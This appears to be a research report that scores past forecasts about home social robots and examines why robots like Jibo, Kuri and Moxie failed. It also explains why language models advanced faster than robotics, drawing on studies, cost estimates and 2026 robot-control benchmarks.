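Sofge was right about the robots. Robotic sex partners were not commonplace in 2025, and people still delivered most pizzas. But he called Boyd's paragraph "the best example" of the report's faults, and took the report as proof that the whole debate about a robot economy was "nothing more than a wild guess". He judged nearly 1,900 respondents largely by the same paragraph that headline writers had picked. Pew had also published cautious answers, some of which turned out to be accurate.

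Frank Tobe, who published The Robot Report, praised Sofge in Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center's "AI, Robotics, and the Future …"* (2014). He complained that a good portion of the coverage was about jobs and sexbots, although the Pew report "barely mentioned" sexbots.

### What TIME's award predicted

Three years later, Tobe himself wrote a misleading headline, *Jibo personal robot tops Time's Best Innovations of 2017* (Tobe, 2017), although Time's list was unranked. Fisk (2017), in *Jibo, the social robot … plus eSight3 and Halo Top*, called the list unranked but numbered it with Jibo first.

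According to Jibo's press release (2017), TIME's editors choose inventions that make the world "better, smarter and-in some cases-a little more fun", so the award was not a forecast of sales. TIME gave checkable dates for some other entries, such as a NASA Mars lander due for launch in May 2018, which left on time, but it gave none for Jibo. The press release also announced a design and engineering honour from the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), the industry's annual fair in Las Vegas. Jibo may have deserved both awards, but neither is evidence of whether owners would still be using the robot after a few months.

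After living with Jibo for a month, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal called it "intriguing, creepy, and annoying—mostly annoying" and told readers that they "definitely shouldn't buy this robot", according to Electronic Design's *Jibo prompts concerns about the illusion of companionship*. She also thought it gave the clearest glimpse yet of machines that listen and relate to people. Her review was much better buying advice than TIME's award, since the company had laid off most of its staff by the following June.

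### Was 2018 the year of the home robot?

In January 2018 the American broadcaster VOA reported from CES, in *Social Robots May Soon Become the Newest Member of the Family*, that "the robot revolution has arrived". Rodolphe Hasselvander, founder of Blue Frog Robotics, said that people were ready for social robots and that everybody would adopt them "in the next few years". His company planned to sell its own robot, Buddy, for about $1,500. His forecast was wrong by any reasonable reading. VOA itself predicted that many families "may" have a robot companion before long, and the word "may" makes that prediction impossible to disprove.

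Other writers were also hopeful. A Dezeen preview of the show was headed "Robots will become our companions", again with no date. In the Daily Herald's *These robots don't want your job. They want your love*, a columnist who had tried Jibo and Kuri wrote that they broke new ground. This was a fair description of the robots, but both makers stopped selling within about a year.

At the end of 2018, a reporter whose article ran in Gizmodo Australia looked back at her own hopes. At CES that January, the chief executive of Mayfield, which made Kuri, had told her that shipments of the robot were on time. Mayfield was already looking for outside partners but had not said so publicly. Her optimism therefore came partly from relying on the chief executive, who knew the most about the company's situation and had the strongest reason not to disclose it.

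Some reporters had been sceptical much earlier. In GBH's *At CES, New Robots Deliver More Coos Than Utility* (2016), an NPR reporter watched Pepper dance and tell a joke about its height, and concluded that it was "not that clear what Pepper really can do for me". The chief scientific officer of Pepper's maker largely agreed, saying that anyone who wanted a Pepper wanted it because it was fun. SoftBank stopped production four and a half years later. In February 2017, ten months before Kuri's shipping date, Wolverton warned readers in *Kuri* (2017) not to expect a robot companion to do too much, "because you might be disappointed". Both reporters turned out to be right, but this report doesn't count their articles as forecasts because neither gave a probability or predicted that a company would close.

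The better-known sceptical articles came later, so they deserve less credit as predictions. *Robots are getting more social. Are humans ready?* (2018), an AP story carried by Arab News, reported that social robots were "losing out to immobile smart speakers", which cost a fraction of the price and often did more. That was correct, but Kuri's maker had stopped production two weeks earlier. Boris Sofman, Anki's chief executive, told AP that nobody could sell a robot for $800 or $1,000 that did less than Alexa. His answer was the $249 Vector, but Anki closed the following spring. By December, The Next Web's *The top 4 trends spotted in this years' robot scene* (2018) concluded that general-purpose consumer robots weren't a business "yet".

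Baggaley (2019) opens with a Yale student who took her robotic puppy almost everywhere, although the article's headline, *New companion robots can't do much but make us love them*, reads like another dismissal. Aibo and Lovot both lasted, and being lovable was most of what they offered.

Gizmodo's reporter may have come closest to anticipating what happened next. She wrote that home robots and voice assistants couldn't hold a conversation for more than a line or two, so they could not comfort anyone after a bad day, and she asked whether they had any point until they could. She did not predict when that would change, or that the change would come in software that needed no robot.

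### Less accurate, or only more selective?

Reporters were mostly more accurate about home robots than the companies they quoted. Even hopeful reporters rarely predicted as much as Hasselvander did, and several expressed doubts about the robots while the makers were still taking orders. Reporters erred mainly when they repeated a maker's forecast without quoting anyone who disputed it.

The Pew coverage was mostly selective rather than inaccurate, though Dickson's headline and account of the 52% were wrong. The two altered percentages are the clearest inaccuracies, but the known changes came mainly from marketers and software sellers, who could use a large number to sell advice or chatbots. The first news story about Ng's forecast quoted him correctly.

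These cases can't show how often the press gets a forecast wrong, because people rarely trace a quotation that stayed accurate. We know about the voice-search figure because several people were annoyed enough to trace it.

We found no systematic study that collects press predictions about AI or robots and scores them for accuracy. The nearest research examines tone and sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published in the year before generative AI took off. The coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on current uses than on speculation about the future. However, an earlier British study found that, in 2018, nearly 60% of the articles it examined were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as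 many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

The two studies are compatible, since one covers three elite American newspapers and the other a range of British outlets, and an article about a product launch can still be cautious. Neither tests whether the predictions came true. Vicsek also found that the tone was more positive when the only people discussing the tools were their developers or vendors, which is how VOA came to report that everybody would soon adopt a robot like Buddy.

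## Why home social robots stalled

Jibo, Kuri and Anki's robots all went off the market in 2018 and 2019. People in the industry soon offered explanations, and five came up repeatedly: smart speakers were cheaper, owners lost interest, the robots could not follow a conversation, they did no physical work, and one sale could not pay for years of upkeep.

Jibo had all five problems, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. We can learn more from robots that avoided one of the problems and still failed, or had one and lasted.

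### Smart speakers at a ninth of the price

Jibo's campaign opened in 2014, before the Amazon Echo went on sale, but by the time Jibo shipped, the Echo had been available for years. In the podcast *Why do all social robots fail in the market?* (Bartneck, 2020), Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai, said that Jibo took pictures, monitored the home and talked, and that a $99 smart speaker could do all of this without motors. Jibo cost nine times as much. Lundy Lewis, a professor who had run three experiments with Jibo, thought the speakers were also "way, way more advanced".

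It was hard to make robots as cheaply as smart speakers. Frederic Kaplan, who worked on Sony's original Aibo, told Bartneck that smartphones had made computers and cameras cheaper, but that good motors had not benefited from mass production in the same way. The speakers also attracted more outside developers. In comments replayed on the podcast, a reviewer said there were 20 million Echo devices and asked why anyone would write software for Jibo instead. If one owner in a hundred tried a new function, its developer would reach 200,000 Echo owners but only about 50 owners of a robot that had sold 5,000 units.

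Price explains Jibo's trouble well, but it does not explain why Anki failed with a much cheaper robot, or why Aibo, Lovot and Paro lasted at much higher prices. Price hurt Jibo so badly because a $99 speaker could do most of what Jibo did, while Paro, a robotic seal, has no comparable rival at that price.

*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of health and care robots in real homes, and only four named cost as a barrier. But study participants usually borrow the robot or get it free, so this count probably understates how much price matters to buyers.

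### How long people kept using them

The best-known long-term study began in October 2012, when a Dutch team started placing 70 robots in homes for six months. The robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit with movable ears. It read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and occasionally made random remarks. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and useful for them to keep using it. According to *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017), the participants were aged 8 to 77, and at every age the main reasons for stopping were that the robot was not enjoyable or useful enough.

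The team also interviewed people from 21 of the households up to six times. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) lists the number of interviews at each stage, which gives some idea of how many stopped.

| Time since the robot arrived | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Same day | 21 |
| 2 weeks | 18 |
| 1 month | 17 |
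| 2 months | 13 |
| 6 months | 7 |

Two-thirds of the interviewees had left the study by six months. Some may have left for reasons unrelated to the robot, so at most two-thirds gave up on it during the study. But people who completed the study could keep their robot, so anyone who still wanted one should have stayed.

Households left at a surprisingly steady rate. If a sixth of those remaining had left each month, the numbers still taking part would have been about 19, 17, 15 and 7, close to the real ones. The figures show no rush of departures when the novelty ended, which the researchers put at about two months. They also show no loyal core after that, though with 21 households a core of two or three would be easy to miss. At the same rate, about two of the 21 would have remained after a year.

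Few people kept using the robot to the end, and most of them said they valued its sociability more than its usefulness. The team's advice to make robots useful came from asking why people had stopped, so the two findings need not conflict. A more useful rabbit might have kept some of those who left. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016), users' opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. The paper attributes the rise to people's tendency to like what they know, but opinions would also rise if dissatisfied users dropped out.

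Karotz may have been unusually easy to give up on because it did not speak Dutch, so its Dutch hosts had to talk to it in English or German. But newer studies of other robots mostly support the general result. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found across their 39 studies that people often lost interest once they knew what a robot could do. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) also found that children used a robot less as the novelty wore off, though use of its main learning activities fell less than use of its jokes and dances.

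People can lose interest in a home robot within a week. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes nine people who had a robot at home for a week of mental exercises designed for dementia. They completed 31 sessions, an average of 3.4 each. Two of them lost interest and stopped, and one completed no sessions, but four of the nine asked to keep the robot for longer. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) found that guilt was one of the things that affected how much older people used a robot they were hosting.

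The longest follow-up shows that people can stop using a robot without wanting to get rid of it. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to 19 Toronto-area families who had, about four years earlier, bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud. Use had dropped sharply after the first year. Some of the decline was inevitable because the children had learned to read. But 18 families still had the robot, and in one, a nine-year-old had cried when its battery ran out because he thought they had killed it.

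Children tire of most toys, but toymakers still make money. Loss of interest does more damage when a robot is expensive enough that buyers read reviews first, or when its maker needs them to keep paying, as SoftBank did with Pepper.

### One turn at a time

Guy Hoffman, the robotics researcher who wrote the 2019 guest article in IEEE Spectrum, thought the central problem was keeping owners engaged over the long term. He blamed much of this on robots treating each exchange as new. A friend can return to yesterday's question about a trip to Florida, or notice that two stories about a boss are alike. People can also talk over each other and still understand. The robots of the time could do none of this, so owners soon heard everything the robots could say.

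On this account, poor conversation is one reason people lost interest. The argument is sensible, but smart speakers had almost the same defect and sold in the tens of millions. Aibo, Lovot and Paro also lasted without conversation, though their buyers had not expected them to converse.

Kaplan told Bartneck that Sony had been clever to start with a dog, because people judge it as a different kind of creature rather than a failed human. Amro Najjar, who studied why these robots failed, said that a humanoid's shape leads people to expect it to hear and understand as a human does. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found a mismatch between expectations and the robot's features in 20 of their 39 studies, while four mentioned cost. Jibo's makers had advertised a talking companion, so buyers noticed when it could not talk as promised.

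### A body that did no work

Meekins (2019) had built several home robots that never reached the market. In *Jibo's goodbye*, he complained that Jibo could not move around the house or pick anything up, and that the phone used to set it up could do everything Jibo did. If a robot's body adds cost but no physical abilities, buyers are paying for motors that only help it express itself.

Cleaning robots are the obvious evidence that people will pay for robots that do useful work. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, people rated five robots as alternatives to a pet and were most receptive to the Roomba, mainly because it cleans. Several said it was hardly a companion, but others had grown fond of it, and one expected to greet it as it went past.

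Some evidence points the other way. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports how often 14 older adults who had spent time with Pepper said they would want to use it in future. Nine said daily, four weekly, and one never, because he wanted a robot that could help him physically. But they were imagining future use, and the nine who wanted Pepper every day also said they did not expect to get bored, which the home studies suggest is optimistic.

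Kaplan thinks a robot for practical work is a different product. He expects a purely social robot to succeed eventually, perhaps by 2040, though he suggested that 2020 might be too early. *Personal robots won't catch on until they become more than a novelty* (2019), a robot maker's opinion piece in The Next Web, argued that being social was not enough and that a robot had to meet a need, which could itself be social, for example among people with dementia or older people living alone. Paro's buyers had this kind of social need.

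Nobody has properly tested whether companion robots would have succeeded if they had done chores, because no company in the 2010s could sell a robot that kept people company and also did several chores. Adding arms would also have made the price problem worse. In Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review, the humanlike and functional robots, some of which had arms, cost about $7,500 on average, while most of the animal-shaped ones cost $100 to $150. The success of robot vacuums shows that people will buy a robot to do a chore, but not that adding a chore to Jibo would have made it a good product at a price people would pay.

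### One sale and years of costs

Unlike a lamp, a robot that relies on its maker's servers costs the maker money for as long as its owner talks to it. The example below uses a robot sold at $800, close to the price of Moxie, a robot for children. All the costs are our assumptions, because the makers did not publish theirs.

Suppose shops and couriers take $160, parts and assembly cost $360, and repairs, returns and customer support cost $70. That leaves $210. Servers then cost $4 for each month of use. If the maker also charges a monthly fee f, and the owner uses the robot for m months, then:

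margin per robot = 210 + (f − 4) × m

The company also has 60 employees who each cost $150,000 a year, or $9 million in total. Dividing that total by the margin per robot gives the number of robots it must sell every year to break even.

| Monthly fee | Months of use | Margin per robot | Sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $186 | 48,000 |
| None | 36 | $66 | 136,000 |
| None | 60 | −$30 | No number is enough |
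| $10 | 6 | $246 | 37,000 |
| $10 | 36 | $426 | 21,000 |

At the steady rate of loss above, the average household would have used Karotz for a little under six months. If the company charges no fee, it earns the most from owners who get bored quickly and loses money on those who keep using the robot for five years. A fee makes loyal owners the best customers, but the company then has to keep people from getting bored.

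The result depends heavily on the server cost. At $1 a month, the maker would keep $150 even from an owner who used the robot for five years without paying a fee. But every version of the example requires selling tens of thousands of robots a year, and Jibo sold thousands in total.

Anki's case is roughly consistent with this explanation. It had nearly 200 employees when it closed. At $150,000 each, they would have cost $30 million a year, almost a third of its 2017 revenue, and Anki also had to pay for parts, shops and advertising. A company with costs like these can sell a lot of robots and still need investors, as Anki did.

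The robots that survived had other sources of money. Lovot has its monthly fee, ElliQ and Paro have institutional buyers, and Sony could afford to lose money on Aibo. When Bartneck asked whether Aibo was a financial success, Cheek answered "Absolutely not" and described it as partly a marketing expense. Kaplan guessed that Sony had sold about 200,000 of the original Aibo, but said one had to compare it with the PlayStation. Sony dropped the original Aibo in 2006.

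Aibo's survival is weaker evidence than it first appears, both for a healthy market and against the price explanation, because a rich parent company can keep an expensive robot on sale without many buyers. Pepper is the main counterexample to the cost explanation. It had monthly fees and a rich parent, but SoftBank still stopped making it because it had too few customers.

### Hoffman's Newton

Hoffman did not think this showed the idea was wrong. He compared the robots to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that was too expensive for what it did and worked badly at its most common tasks. Apple launched it in 1993 and discontinued it in 1998. Palm then dominated the early 2000s with similar devices, and smartphones followed. Hoffman expected Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo to be failed forerunners of successful social robots in the same way, and he bet that "it will not be long" before an entrepreneur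 found a product that worked.

He was confident because he believed a physical object moving around someone's home creates an emotional bond that a voice alone cannot. As evidence, he mentioned a podcaster who had called himself a cynic but choked up when his Jibo said goodbye.

*LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024) comes close to directly testing whether a body helps. It compared three groups of students, who did therapy exercises with a language-model robot, a chatbot or worksheets. Many worksheet users gave up before the second week, and many chatbot users did the exercises only when they felt stressed. The robot's users were more positive about daily sessions, and many kept going in the second week. Seeing the robot in the room reminded them to do the exercises. This is evidence that a body helps, but the study covered only about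 two weeks, and 18 of the 21 Karotz interviewees were also still using their robot at that point. The results therefore don't show whether the body or the novelty of a new gadget made the difference.

A body can also make things worse. A plain speaker that mishears someone is merely annoying, but in a brain study reported in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), people grew more suspicious of a humanoid that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that seeing a robot as humanlike or animal-like encouraged use in 27 studies but discouraged it in 14, partly by raising expectations.

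Hoffman was right that people become attached to robots. Twelve of the 19 Luka families described theirs with affection or concern for its wellbeing. But those families had mostly stopped using the robot, so attachment did not lead to regular use. Attachment is not unique to social robots either. Banino (2026) points out in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that people name their robot vacuums and even mourn them. Vacuum companies get this attachment without designing for it.

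Hoffman's bet had no date, so it doesn't meet this report's rule for counting forecasts. But his comparison suggests how soon a successor should have come. Palm's first organiser went on sale in 1996, two years before Apple dropped the Newton. More than seven years after Hoffman wrote, no home social robot has had anything like Palm's success. We would mark his expectation of an early successor as wrong, but his broader claim that one will come remains open. Meekins similarly predicted a winner within ten years of March 2019, so he has until 2029.

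Conversational software on phones was arguably the successor. It took over much of what Jibo was meant to do, as phones had done with the Newton. But Hoffman can't count this as a success, because he had argued that software without a body could not create the same bond.

### Robots that could hold a conversation

Language models made it possible to test whether home robots had stalled because they were poor at conversation. Moxie, a small children's robot made by the American company Embodied, used a model like ChatGPT's for open-ended conversation, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. It went on sale in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so its early owners probably had a less capable version.

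In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. It could not give refunds for Moxie, its $799 robot, Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that Moxie would stop working once its cloud services ended, probably within days, and offered parents a letter to help explain this to their children.

Embodied blamed its closure on a failed round of investment, while AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* blamed the cost of running the language model. Both could be true if the running costs put investors off, but we found no figures for those costs. Better conversation did not save the company. It may have made the robot more expensive to run, and the children who had the longest conversations would have cost Embodied the most.

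Moxie is only one case, and its failed investment round may have been bad luck. ElliQ has done better. Intuition Robotics added a language model to it in early 2024 and kept operating. But New York State, ElliQ's most important customer, had agreed to distribute it in 2022, before that upgrade, so the state can't have chosen it for good conversation.

Language models have since spread to cheaper products. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes AI moving into toys, dolls and robots built to befriend children. A child-development expert in the story saw real promise in them, but also a risk that they would crowd out human relationships. In September, *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) recommended a long MIT Technology Review article on AI companions for neurodivergent children and whether they could "deliver for the long haul", which is still the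 right question two years after Moxie.

The best evidence that conversation mattered is the recent growth in Chinese sales of AI companion robots. Language models may well be the reason for this growth, but lower prices or curiosity would also raise sales, and sales figures don't show how many of the robots will still be in use next year. Long-term studies don't yet settle this either. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that much of the research on robots in everyday settings dates from before they could converse through language models.

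Some of the newest designs do not put conversation first. In May 2026 Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, unveiled a furry prototype called Familiar, which Banino says could pass at first glance for a plusher successor to Aibo. Its makers say it is more than a robotic pet and that its personality develops with the relationship. In October the Singapore company OKA Technology unveiled Mori, which reacts to its owner like a pet, according to Mangalam (2026) in *Mori might be the cutest AI companion robot yet*. Neither has a sales record yet, but companies with access to good language models are still building animal-like robots, the type that lasted before.

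### Which causes mattered most

We rank the loss of interest first because it is the only cause researchers have measured repeatedly in people's homes, across different robots, age groups and countries. It also explains why Pepper struggled even though SoftBank had plenty of money.

The cost of upkeep is the second-best explanation. It fits the closures of Anki and Embodied and the unusual ways the survivors were funded, but the makers' real costs are unknown. It also explains the closures better than it explains the low demand for robots. Most of these companies could probably have covered their costs with a few hundred thousand loyal, paying owners.

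The third explanation is that the robots did no physical work. Robot vacuum sales make this plausible, and it helps explain why owners got bored, but nobody could build the robot needed to test it. The fourth is the robots' price compared with that of a smart speaker, which was probably decisive for Jibo but explains little about Anki.

Poor conversation ranks last among the reasons home social robots stalled, lower than most people would have guessed in 2019. Smart speakers sold despite the same flaw, animal-like robots lasted without conversation, and Moxie closed even though it could converse. The rank of poor conversation is the most likely to change, because owners have had only a few years with robots that converse well. If the Chinese buyers of 2026 are still talking to their robots in 2028, it should move well up the list.

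The barrier that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review found most often, in 23 of the 39 studies, is missing from the usual five causes: the robots worked badly. They broke down, misheard people, lost their connection or got stuck, and some people stopped using them as a result. Most of those studies involved older people and care robots, and the review left out toys, so we can't say how far this applies to Jibo's or Anki's customers.

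## Why language agents advanced so fast

By the end of 2022, developers of language software had everything they needed: a network design that could learn from huge amounts of text, a reason to build bigger models, a cheap way to make them helpful, and a means of reaching people. Robot makers could borrow the network design, but they lacked the recordings to train it on and had to sell each user a machine.

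### How software learned to converse

In June 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, which they built for translation, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, so details from early in a long passage tended to fade. A transformer compares each word directly with the others in view and scores how relevant each one is. The scores determine how much information it takes from each word. In training it can do this for every word at once, which suits graphics chips.

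The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. English needs about 50,000 of them, according to Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, and GPT-3 turned each one into a list of 12,288 numbers. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. A model can more easily predict the next line of a recipe or a help-desk chat if it has picked up something about cooking or computers, so training teaches it more than grammar.

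In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's "loss", the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. When model size and data grew along with the computing, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of computing used in training and C₀ is a constant. Using ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 2.0 falls to 1.78. The model's typical probability for the correct token then rises from about 13.5% to 17%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

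These returns look poor, but they were predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, which made the supply of text even more important.

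A language model trained only to continue text is poor at conversation. For example, it may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, described a remedy in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model was trained to give answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

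In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a web chatbot built on a model trained in a similar way. It had 100 million weekly users within a year and 1.2 billion by December 2026. DoNews reports that more than 100 million people pay for it, about one user in twelve. The rest could try it without buying anything because they already owned a phone or computer. At the 2024 rate of roughly 600,000 robots a year, makers of consumer robots for uses other than chores would need about 2,000 years to reach 1.2 billion people.

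### Where robots fell behind

Robot makers could use the transformer too. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google adapted language models to robots. In SayCan, a system from April 2022, a language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, but other software had to move the arm. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, took a written instruction and a camera image and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Engineers call this kind of model a vision-language-action model.

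RT-2 could apply some of its general knowledge to new requests, but its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and sent only one to three commands a second. A robot can drop a glass during a half-second pause that a chatbot user would barely notice.

Human feedback is also harder to collect for robots. A contractor can compare two written answers in a minute, but comparing two attempts at loading a dishwasher requires a robot to make both attempts and a person to reset the dishes in between.

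The largest difference is in the training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. A rough check of the text alone gives a similar figure. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 86,000 years.

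Robot training needs video matched with the commands sent to the motors. People usually collect this by steering a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, repeatedly. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which a group of robots and people had collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, collecting a dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

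Nobody expects the rate of data collection to stay the same. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year, they would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. If robots needed only a hundredth as much data as language models, companies would collect enough in ten years with the same doubling. Goldberg's figure is therefore a better measure of the gap in 2025 than a forecast of when it will close. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots.

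Other sources of data also have problems. According to Goldberg, simulations work well for flying, walking and even backflips, but are unreliable for handling objects. The outcome of a grasp depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. This is probably a large part of why robots could run before they could reliably fold laundry. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough to train robots.

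Goldberg recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can start doing useful work and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but the amount of data Ambi collected supports his recommendation. However, the data lacks variety, and robots can't learn a task like buttoning a shirt from sorting packages.

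### What a video of hands leaves out

Brooks thinks more video would not solve the problem, because it doesn't record the most important information, which is touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she could still see what she was doing, but she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

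He also argues that earlier successes of machine learning relied on technologies that people had built for other purposes. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech, cameras had long stored images for people to look at later, and writing had done the same for words. No comparable technology records and replays touch. A video of someone tying a shoelace omits how hard they pulled, whereas a document contains nearly everything its reader needs.

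Companies that train robots on large datasets disagree. Figure, which makes humanoids, says its robots see and move enough like people to learn from everyday video. Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Christian Hubicki, a robotics researcher, told Business Insider that several camera angles probably capture details such as the positions of joints and fingers. That answers Goldberg's objection about precision better than Brooks's objection about force.

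Their best general argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton wrote in 2019 that methods that use more computing had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Experts on speech and images had also thought their problems needed special treatment. Brooks replies that in each case people still had to choose what to feed into the learning system, and that robot companies are choosing the wrong thing.

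The companies gained a new argument in 2026, when OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of models built for robots. The robotics company XDOF then tested its successor on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The new model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It could also tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

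If models can transfer what they learned from text and images, robots may need far less than 100,000 years of their own data. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this transfer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the newest models control robots much better than their coding skill would predict, and suggests that their makers may have trained them specifically for robots.

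The T-shirt result is also weaker evidence about touch than it might seem. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had pointed out a year earlier that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by sight, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no feeling in its fingers. A light bulb is a better test, because screwing one in means finding the thread, which people do largely by feel. Google DeepMind's own figures for an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show a robot hand succeeding in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The same hand tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. These results fit Brooks's argument, though poor finger control could also explain them.

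### Car parts, dishes and laundry

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. It tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The humanoid succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

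This shows that a humanoid can do a real, repetitive task in a place where people work. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the trial's length or the robot's speed. A home is harder because the objects vary and nobody arranges them in bins. Even 96% may not be enough there. If 96% were the success rate for each item, a robot would put away 20 items without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). At the 99.9% that Brooks expects of a product, it would do so 98% of the time.

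Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers more kinds of task, but only in simulation. General language models controlled a humanoid by writing and running code. They practised each of ten tasks five times, kept their notes and programs, and then were tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2.

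Astra succeeded in every attempt at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. These account for 30 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 31 of the other 70 episodes, or 44%. Every model did badly on the two most domestic tasks. In 90 combined attempts, the models put five dishes in the dishwasher rack and left no laundry in the washing machine.

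The models coped with unfamiliar rooms, which is encouraging for home use. In every navigation episode, every model walked to its goal without disturbing a package. The failures with dishes and laundry are harder to interpret because, as Goldberg warns, simulated physical contact is unreliable. A real robot might do better or worse.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar split in another simulated test, held in October. Four leading language models followed instructions and judged space better than specialised robot models did, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

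Speed and cost are further obstacles. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model fully completes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams about the September version, though he said its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

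### Companions without bodies

In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures include anyone who had done so even once, so they don't show how many have a lasting attachment to a program.

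Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI, or heavy use may leave less time for friends, and a single survey can't separate these two explanations. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most were not using AI to replace all human company.

Forecasters who expected machine companions were partly right about the demand, but they expected robots rather than phone apps. A phone can't move around a home by itself, but it already has a microphone, a screen and an internet connection, and its owner has already paid for it. The app's maker can also replace the underlying model overnight, while a robot maker can't improve a motor that way.

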